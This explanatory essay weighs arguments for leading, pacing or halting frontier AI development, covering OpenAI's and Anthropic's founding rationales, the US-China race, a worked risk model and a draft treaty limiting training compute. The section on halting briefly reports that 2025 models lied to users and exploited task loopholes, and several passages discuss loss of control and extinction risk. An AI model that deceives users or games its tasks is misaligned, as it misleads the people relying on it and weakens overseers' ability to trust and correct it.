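# Whether AI developers should lead or halt, and whether limits are negotiated only after a threat is concrete

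## What leading, halting and limiting frontier AI mean

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems that exist or are in development at a given time. Some of the people who build it think it could end very badly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading developers, counts losing control of AI systems among the serious risks. Anthropic builds frontier AI anyway because he thinks abstaining would deprive humanity of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Others who share the worry conclude that the work should stop or slow down. Much of the disagreement comes from different predictions about whether anyone can prevent powerful AI and when governments will agree to limits.

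### Who builds it

At the end of 2026, three American companies led frontier AI development. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. Independent tests fit that description. On 17 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and another Anthropic model (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Such rankings cover only released models, so they may miss some of what companies have in-house.

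The group is small partly because the hardware is so expensive. Developers need enormous computing capacity, or "compute", which analysts often measure in equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the end of 2025: about 1.7 million H100 equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The margins of error are wide, and Google DeepMind may have had more than OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, so anyone who wanted to restrain them could also go to the companies that own it. Five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

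Epoch AI also estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Despite China's small share, Gul names some fifteen Chinese firms with their own models, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, ByteDance and the food-delivery company Meituan.

In this debate, a lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival in capability, and its size depends on the measure. In September 2026, Chan and Castillo (2026) quoted the policy scholar Samm Sacks in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, where she called the gap "narrow and fragile". In November, Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Between those two publications, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index so that 60 per cent of it rests on private tests or held-out answers. On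 the new version, the best entry in the open-weights category, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46 against the leader's 58, a gap of 12 points, up from 3. Points do not convert neatly into months, but a jump that large is a reason to treat any single figure for the lead with caution.

Ferguson (2026) describes the result as two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. This concentration makes both races easier to influence, since a US rule would cover every company at the very front, and a rule that both the US and China enforced would cover more than four-fifths of the compute.

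### Leading, halting, pacing and agreeing

Leading here means deliberately staying at or near the front to influence how the technology turns out. Anthropic's version for companies is the "race to the top", in which a safety-minded company's practices push rivals to match them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind, and concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. For countries, Anthropic argues in a paper on two scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead and should avoid making it easier for China's rulers to catch up. Leading in this second sense aims to keep a rival behind rather than to have it copy the leader.

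To halt, or pause, is to stop developing more capable AI, for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. Existing systems can stay in use. Proposals vary in length and scope. An open letter of March 2023 asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time, for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long written on the dangers of AI, replied in TIME that the letter asked for too little. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, until people can build it safely.

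Pacing is continuing development at a deliberately slower rate so that safety work can keep up. Amodei explicitly distinguishes it from halting. Under pacing, training continues, but companies take adequate time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. At the end of November, Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported one case of pacing, in which a single company delayed one pretraining run by six weeks. Pretraining is the initial stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that such a delay, if other research continues, puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. The model behind this estimate may be somewhat off, and Lifland thinks the figure is a little low. Because the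 term "pacing" doesn't specify how much slower development must be, a developer can pace in name while hardly slowing at all, and a slowdown that lasts long enough starts to look like a pause.

An agreed limit is a restriction that two or more parties accept on the understanding that the others accept it too. It can be a halt, a maximum speed or a ban on one dangerous thing, often called a red line. The agreement distinguishes it from a company's own policy. Under its safety framework, for instance, OpenAI is to "halt further development" if a model passes a critical level of skill at cyberattack before adequate safeguards exist, but OpenAI wrote that threshold and can rewrite it. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* advocates aligning and strengthening the companies' thresholds and having governments make limits binding. Parties to any such agreement need verification, the means of checking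 that the others are keeping it.

### One company, one country, all countries

One company, one country or all countries together can take any of these courses, and the case for each course depends on who takes it. For example, if one company halts alone, its competitors, who may be in the same city, can continue. A country that halts can bind all its own companies, but its foreign rivals carry on. If all countries halt, the only remaining rivals are those who cheat, so the argument becomes less about competition and more about verifying that everyone has stopped.

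Amodei's plan for pacing has three steps that roughly follow this division. Anthropic took the first step alone by committing to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would coordinate, though some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones.

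Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why so few people ask a company to stop by itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone slowed. Fortune (2026) found the same reasoning behind a staff letter of July 2026, and reported that the labs want rules that bind everyone at once and a neutral party to check, because a lab that slows alone falls behind less cautious rivals. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. They did not ask their employers to stop. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, asks for a treaty because it does not expect companies or countries to give up their competitive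 advantage for long while others keep theirs.

Many disputes arise because a reply addresses the wrong level. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing, and that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs to take part, as Futurism reported. Internet Governance Project (2026) replied with a passage from its earlier research, which held that the United States, China and other powers would hardly "trust each other enough to stop unilaterally". But a treaty exists so that no state has to stop unilaterally. In the same passage, the Project also doubted that governments would open their software and hardware to inspection by other states. That objection does apply to the proposal, and is much harder to answer.

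David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, made a similar argument in September, after the heads of three rival labs had endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would expose the calls for a slowdown as a bid for favourable regulation. Whether a company will slow down alone is some evidence of its sincerity, but little evidence of whether a coordinated slowdown would work, since the case for coordination starts from the premise that slowing down alone puts a company at too great a disadvantage.

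Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. That is a reason against a pause by the United States alone, but not against one that China also joined and kept. His other reasons, that the benefits are great and that safe AI is possible, apply no matter who pauses.

A proposal can also use several levels in turn. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the effort is serious, followed by a determined attempt at an international deal. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed set on racing, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Critics who object that an American pause simply hands the future to Beijing overlook this last step.

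### The dangers at issue

Three dangers recur in the debate. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue unintended goals and become too capable to stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats human extinction as a plausible result, either as the systems' aim or as a side effect. The second is misuse, in which people use AI for harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The third is concentration of power, in which a government, a company or a small group uses AI to repress or dominate everyone else. All three appear in an earlier essay by Amodei, which Semafor summarised as a warning about AI seizing power, autocratic states using it for repression and individuals making bioweapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that a race between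 states also brings a danger of war, because each side comes to fear that the other is about to overtake it.

People who rank these dangers differently tend to favour different courses. Someone who mainly fears a dictatorship armed with superintelligence will care almost entirely about who is ahead. Someone who mainly fears loss of control will care more about how much time the leader has and how carefully it works than about its nationality. Misuse complicates both views, because it does not require the best model. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, only six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. Restraint by the top three companies alone would therefore delay misuse less than one might hope.

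### Two claims and how they interact

The inevitability argument is that someone will build powerful AI no matter what any one actor does, so careful actors should build it first. The timing claim is that leaders negotiate limits on a technology only after its danger becomes concrete.

The inevitability argument depends mostly on who counts as "any one actor." It is most plausible for a single company and less plausible for the United States, given its share of the world's compute. It does not cover the United States and China acting together. Its conclusion also requires the premise that having careful actors in front makes the outcome safer, not merely earlier.

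The claim that limits are negotiated only after a threat is concrete is ambiguous, because "concrete" can mean different things. The atomic bomb, the usual example, had destroyed two cities before governments began to negotiate over it. For AI, the word could mean a disaster or a warning shot, which is an incident that shows a danger clearly without yet being a catastrophe. If a warning shot is enough, the AI incidents of 2026 might already qualify, and the claim would give no reason to delay negotiations.

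Each claim affects what follows from the other. If limits do come only late, companies and countries can only act individually until then, and it matters a great deal who is ahead when the danger becomes clear. The leader will have set the safety practices of the intervening years and will probably have the strongest bargaining position. If early limits are possible, racing may destroy the chance of an agreement and so help make it true that limits come only late. The inevitability argument leaves this out. Rendall and colleagues think the danger is real, because China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and an American rush to build it could provoke the race that Washington believes it is already in.

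Waiting to negotiate limits also uses up the leader's limited time. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China before Chinese projects pull ahead. He also thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. Wang estimates the lead at six to nine months, so slowing down for even one year would let Chinese projects pull ahead unless the lead grows or China cooperates. Lifland, who believes that very low risk would take many years of slowdown, concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary.

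## The case for leading because powerful AI will be built anyway

OpenAI began with the argument that AI would be built anyway. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would earn start-up-style pay if it worked. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation". The exchange became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* has the full text.

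Altman's email leaves most of the reasoning unstated. He doesn't explain why Google would do worse, or consider whether a second project might make Google hurry. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI before long, whatever we do.
2. How dangerous it turns out to be depends on who builds it and how.
3. We would build it more carefully, or use it better, than whoever would otherwise be in front.
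4. If we take part, we have a real chance of being in front, or of changing how those in front behave.
5. Our taking part does not add more danger, by hurrying everyone, than our care removes.

Therefore, we should build powerful AI and try to stay at or near the front.

"We" can be a company or a country. The conclusion needs all five premises. Without premise 2, for example, it would not matter who came first. Amodei thinks the danger depends on developers' choices, such as how closely they examine a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He recalls that when he entered the field, some people instead thought of building AI as "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster. If they were right, a careful builder would gain nothing by taking part.

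People who accept this argument need only believe that leaving powerful AI to others is more dangerous than building it themselves, not that building it is safe. They can therefore think the chance of catastrophe is quite high and still work on AI.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

Two years after the email, OpenAI's founders were applying premise 3 to one another. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, told Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's name for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.) Sutskever and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create such a dictatorship. But they told Musk that the company structure under negotiation could give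 him the same absolute control, and told Altman that they had been unable to fully trust his judgement. All four had agreed that someone better than Google should build AI first, but they could not agree on which of them it should be.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to lead in AI, but also to stop competing under certain conditions. It wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. But it also worried that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would therefore stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

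The second commitment follows from the inevitability argument. If the reason for racing is that a careless project would otherwise win, that reason no longer applies once a careful project is ahead, and further racing only takes time away from the leader. A developer's willingness to make this commitment is therefore a fair test of whether it believes the argument or simply wants to win. The weakness of OpenAI's version was that OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was value-aligned and how close it was to building AGI, and it left the specifics to case-by-case agreements.

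The promise became looser over time. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes it as a clause about helping other organisations to advance safety instead of racing them late in AGI development. Altman (2026) does not mention it in *Our principles*, and instead expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, takes the omission to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. Altman did not expressly withdraw the promise, but rivals could not count on a commitment that OpenAI has stopped repeating.

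His reason for building has also changed, from building powerful AI before Google did in 2015 to mainly spreading the technology widely in the 2026 principles. He now fears a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. That fear resembles the founders' worry about dictatorship, but the remedy is different. Putting AI in as many hands as possible gives a developer no clear point at which to stop, whereas a developer trying to be first can stop once someone trustworthy is ahead.

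### Anthropic and the race to the top

Anthropic's founding team included people who had led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model, at OpenAI. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape its model's character, Askell and Carlsmith call the company's position peculiar because it builds something it thinks may be among the most dangerous technologies in history. They describe this as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave that ground to developers who care less about safety. They also write that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. The strategy is therefore second-best, chosen by a company that takes everyone else's behaviour as roughly given.

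Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety research needs frontier models, a reason missing from Altman's email. Large models differ in kind from small ones, and the differences sometimes appear suddenly. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods also work only on large models, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their claims. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, someone will have to demonstrate it, and Anthropic expects that to require large models. OpenAI made a similar point in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where it said its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

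This is a good reason for careful researchers to have access to frontier models, but a weaker one for racing to build them first. A laboratory slightly behind the leaders could study most of the same problems, and a government could in principle require the leaders to give outside researchers access. Anthropic's answer, as Askell and Carlsmith explain, is that commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more say over policy and industry norms.

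In 2023, Anthropic called the need for large models "a difficult trade-off", since safety-minded research could speed up dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave the most careful people studying outdated systems. It also said its strategy would change with how hard safety proved to be. If safety proved easy, little would depend on Anthropic. If it proved hard but solvable, the company's research would matter most. If it proved unsolvable, Anthropic's job would be to provide the evidence and warn others. In a case close to that one, its role could include steering collective effort into safety research "and halting AI progress in the meantime".

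Anthropic's founding argument, like OpenAI's, allows for a change of course, and again the developer has to decide when to make it. Anthropic warned that the signs that it should do so might be sudden and hard to spot, and that the worst case could look like the best one until very powerful AI existed. In that case, the company would have to raise the alarm about its own product while it seemed to be working well.

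The race to the top is Anthropic's theory of how a careful developer reduces the danger from other companies' models as well as its own. Amodei says that other companies can adopt safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and that detailed public accounts of the risks improve outside oversight. He explains the effect of recruiting most fully. Many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because the company was known for some responsible practice. When such a candidate accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because nobody directs it. Customers and the press sometimes exert the same kind of pressure.

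For this to work, good researchers have to be scarce, enough of them have to care about safety, and losing those researchers has to hurt a company more than adopting the practice would. A rival might well publish a safety policy to attract a few star candidates, but it is less likely to hold back a finished model for six months to do so. Easy, visible practices would therefore probably spread first. Unless outsiders can check what companies do, rivals also have a reason to seek a reputation for safety without adopting the practice. Amodei's account is first-hand, but he has the most reason to believe it, and he does not name a practice that spread this way.

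In Altman's email, the whole benefit came from being first, but in Amodei's version of the argument, a developer in third place can do some good, because its rivals still compete with it for staff. He thinks a developer has more influence on its rivals when it is ahead, though, so it still has a reason to want the lead.

### The national version

Applied to countries, the argument is that the United States must stay ahead of China. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Altman had used the same comparison nine years earlier, but for a nonprofit whose technology would belong to the world rather than a national programme. The Cold War was another common comparison. In a hearing transcript from the U.S. Congress (2025), the chairman of a House committee recalls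 that American innovation helped defeat communism, says that the country faces "a similar moment now", and asks how it can stay ahead.

President Trump gave the shortest version of this argument in September 2026, the day after Amodei had called for a slower pace. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted there could be guardrails, but attributed the warnings to "negative forces" who, he said, were raising things that would not happen. He also suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks. This claim serves as premise 3 in his argument, though he did not explain how winning would help.

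David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, has made the fuller case. In January he worried that Americans could lose the AI race through too much pessimism (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). In June, as Trump's allies argued over restricting access to the most advanced American models, he wrote that the country would depart from a "pro-innovation" strategy "at our peril" (Axios, 2026, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*). That month he also put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

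In July, Sacks pointed to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI. It was the first Chinese model to top Frontend Code Arena, a ranking of models' coding ability. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports his conclusion that if the United States slowed itself down with rules, other countries would not follow them. The model showed that Chinese developers could come close to the frontier, but a coding test cannot show whether they would continue if both governments agreed to stop.

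Trump and Sacks's argument has the same structure as Anthropic's, but it responds to a different danger. In September Sacks told CBS News, for *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". He worries about a world in which China has the best AI. In their version, premise 2 means that the leader in AI will dominate everyone else, and premise 3 means that America would use that position better than China would. Premise 5 almost disappears, since someone who doesn't think the technology is very dangerous has little reason to object to hurrying it. The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September fits this view. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

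Sacks considers six to nine months a thin lead that regulation could easily wipe out. Amodei also wants democracies to stay ahead of China, but he fears losing control of AI too, so he sees a lead as time that democracies can use to work on safety.

Applying the argument to countries instead of companies also changes who counts as careful. Altman wanted to beat Google in 2015, but the national version treats Google as careful, along with every other American company, however they behave. Someone who accepts both versions must believe that the differences between American developers matter a great deal and that the difference between America and China matters more.

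### The benefits of building it

People who want to lead also expect great good from AI. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. This is partly personal for him, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expects many more candidate drugs, with larger effects and fewer safety problems, including drugs for diseases that have never been treated successfully, and whole new kinds of therapy. Altman looks forward to "widespread flourishing" and to people having far more power over their own lives.

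This argument does not depend on premise 1. If AI will do that much good, there is a reason to build it even if everyone could agree to stop, and each year of delay means deaths that AI could have prevented.

The argument from inevitability weakens the argument from benefits. If others will build AI whatever Anthropic does, they will also deliver most of the cures, and humanity loses little of the benefit when one company abstains. Amodei fears that abstaining means either losing the benefits or leaving AI to authoritarian powers, which would require that nobody else builds it or that only the wrong people do. Those may be the main possibilities if the United States as a whole abstains. If a single American company abstains, it is more likely that its American competitors will carry on without it, and the loss will be whatever that company would have done better than they do.

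The harm from delaying AI also depends on what else is holding back its benefits. A candidate drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation, and Amodei expects AI to "jam or overload" the system unless governments reform it. If approval becomes the bottleneck, delaying AI by a year would postpone cures by less than a year.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the premises interact. Nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a careless developer runs a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe if it builds powerful AI first, and a careful one runs a 10 per cent risk. If the careful developer stays out, the careless one builds it first and the risk is 20 per cent. If the careful developer enters and has a 40 per cent chance of being first, the total risk falls to 16 per cent.

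| What the careful developer does | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains, and the careless developer builds it | 100% × 20% | 20% |
| Enters, and is first 40% of the time | 40% × 10% + 60% × 20% | 16% |
| Enters, and the added hurry raises all risks by a quarter | 40% × 12.5% + 60% × 25% | 20% |
| Abstains, which gives a 20% chance of a successful halt | 20% × 0% + 80% × 20% | 16% |

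The second row shows the most favourable case for the inevitability argument. In the third row, the new competitor makes everyone cut corners, which eliminates the gain. The fourth row drops premise 1. If abstaining gives a one-in-five chance of a halt, and a halt counts as no risk, then abstaining does exactly as well as entering does in the second row.

More generally, let *c* be the careless developer's risk, *s* the careful one's, and *p* the chance that the careful one is first. Let *k* be the factor by which its entry multiplies every risk, and *h* the chance of a halt if it abstains, assuming that entry rules a halt out. Entering is safer when

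*k* × [*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *c*] < (1 − *h*) × *c*.

With the numbers above, this becomes 0.8 × *k* < 1 − *h*. The two problems together can remove the advantage even if each is too small to do so alone. For example, if entry raised every risk by an eighth and abstaining gave a 10 per cent chance of a halt, both courses would carry a risk of 18 per cent.

The possibility of a halt matters here only because the careful developer rules it out by entering. If the chance of a halt were 20 per cent whether or not the developer entered, the total risk would be 12.8 per cent (four-fifths of 16) if it entered and 16 per cent if it abstained. A company can therefore think a halt quite possible and still have a reason to build, provided that building does not make the halt less likely.

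In a race to the top, the careful developer's example may also make the careless one safer. Suppose it cuts the careless developer's risk from 20 to 16 per cent. The total risk would then be 16 per cent even if the careful developer never came first, and 13.6 per cent if it came first 40 per cent of the time. If the added hurry raised every risk by a quarter, the 13.6 per cent would become 17 per cent, still below the 20 per cent for staying out. Influence on rivals can therefore justify taking part even when the chance of coming first is not enough to do so.

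The careful developer's own 10 per cent is also doubtful, because it assumes that the developer stays careful with a rival close behind. If competition pushed its risk up to 15 per cent, entering would reduce the total only from 20 to 18 per cent. Every developer that thinks itself more careful than the rest can also make the same argument for entering. If three of them enter one after another and each raises all risks by a tenth, together they raise them by a third, although each counted only its own tenth.

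### Which premise each version needs most

Premise 1 is easy to defend for a single company, because one company's decision to abstain would do little to make a halt more likely. Altman's 2015 version depends most on premise 3, because its whole benefit comes from replacing Google with someone better. Anthropic's depends most on premise 5, because the prominence that lets it influence other companies also gives them a rival to catch up with. The good practices it spreads therefore have to outweigh how much it speeds up AI development.

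The national version of the argument depends most on premise 1, which is also harder to defend in that version. The United States has enough of the world's compute that its actions could change whether and how fast anyone, including China, builds superintelligence. Trump and Sacks also rely on an unusually strong form of premise 2, in which being ahead determines nearly everything. If a lead of some months gives only that many months of advantage, "whoever wins AI wins" is no longer a reason to take large risks for the lead.

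The case from benefits does not need premise 1, but it assumes that people can build powerful AI safely enough to enjoy its benefits. Amodei believes they can, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

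## The case for halting

Unlike Amodei, advocates of a halt want developers to stop until someone shows how to build powerful AI safely. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that nobody yet knows how to make AI at or above human level behave as its developers intend. He writes that people who tell him not to worry cannot offer a method that reliably controls even current systems. He does not rule out that researchers will find one, and he wants a massive collective effort to look for it.

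*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary published by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025, gives several reasons for pessimism. An automated process sets the billions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour, whereas developers write ordinary software line by line. Nobody can tell from these numbers why a model did something, or edit them to give it a chosen goal. The models of 2025 still lied to users and exploited loopholes in their tasks, despite developers' efforts to prevent both. Much harder problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure, so developers could not learn from their mistakes as they usually do.

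### If control fails, it does not matter who built it

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. The title includes "anyone" because they think a careful builder would fail too. Bengio applies the same reasoning to countries. He prefers democracies to autocracies and worries about China, but he writes that if humanity loses control of superintelligence, "it won't matter what kind of political system one prefers".

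If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a careful developer in the lead is no safer than a careless one. In the formula from the worked example, the careful developer's risk *s* then equals the careless one's risk *c*, so entering the race is safer only if *k* < 1 − *h*. This is never true, because *k* is at least 1 and *h* cannot be negative.

When all developers run a high risk of catastrophe, being slightly more careful than a rival is a weak reason to enter the race. Suppose the careless developer runs a 95 per cent risk and the careful one 90 per cent. If the careful developer enters and has a 40 per cent chance of being first, the total risk is 93 per cent. Abstaining would result in the same total risk if it created only about a 2 per cent chance of a halt. With the earlier risks of 20 and 10 per cent, that chance had to be 20 per cent. The most pessimistic people therefore have good reason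 to pursue a treaty even if they think it unlikely.

Bengio's premise, that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, is weaker and does not by itself imply that all builders are equally likely to fail. A careful developer might still have better odds, for instance because it would notice trouble earlier and stop. An advocate of halting can reply that stopping would then be what saved everyone, and that a developer with a rival a few months behind would struggle to stop for long.

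MIRI argues in its draft that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is enough to justify a halt, because governments already impose strict rules on nuclear power and other industries for risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

### How expecting a race keeps it going

In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) denies that AGI is inevitable and proposes a way to prevent it. People who build AI because they think others will build it anyway give everyone else the same reason to build it. Elon Musk, for example, signed a public call for a pause in 2023 and founded xAI the same year. According to MIRI's draft, he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. Other developers could then cite xAI as one more rival and a reason to keep building.

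But expectations are only one cause of the race. Some developers want money or prestige and would continue even if they thought a halt was possible. Persuading people that AI is not inevitable might remove an excuse and make governments more willing to negotiate, but those developers would not stop without a binding rule. Bengio makes the more modest claim that even if most of the science for human-level AI already exists, people can still influence how it is used, and that lowering the chance of catastrophe would be worthwhile even if it did not eliminate the risk.

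### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the appeal Musk signed, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Staff at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, wrote it in consultation with Bengio and other experts. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and cover all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. Meanwhile, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, to ensure that systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

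More than 31,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause, but no leading developer paused. The letter asked for a pause of at least six months and set a task to complete during it, but did not expressly make resumption depend on finishing that task. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) concedes that the government measures the institute wanted would take longer than six months, but expresses the hope that a pause would help to "channel the political will" for them.

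The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 replaced the fixed period with conditions. Its signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They include the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, national security adviser under Barack Obama (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The Future of Life Institute now counts about 134,000 signatures.

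According to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description fits the first condition better than the second, which would let the public refuse superintelligence even if scientists agreed it was safe. The statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met.

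Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to act immediately. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wrote that they should not wait for "another warning shot", which implies that he thinks there has already been at least one. Three months earlier, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argued that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. That is true of AI that a government knows it cannot control. A government that expects to keep control may see its interests differently, so a treaty would also require the main powers to agree about the danger.

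### How the draft treaty would work

MIRI's draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. The two countries would be the first members of its executive council and would bring in other countries with offers of security and access to AI infrastructure, or with sanctions if necessary.

The main rule would limit the compute used to train a model, measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need its approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is low by recent standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

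To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence and police agencies would look for existing chips through supply records, power use, inspections and whistleblowers, and the coalition would track new ones from the few companies that make them. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors at these facilities would check whether the owners were running existing models or training new ones. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take roughly two years to reach the upper limit but about a week to reach the lower one, so the rule would do much more to prevent large secret training runs than medium-sized ones.

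These limits would soon become too loose if algorithms kept improving. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after about 15 months developers could train a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 without exceeding the upper limit. After a little more than four years, they could train, without any approval, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today.

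The coalition would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes cheating harder to detect. It would check compliance through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research, which makes checking compliance more feasible.

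If a country openly defied the rules, coalition members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. They could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, wording that could cover sabotage or military force.

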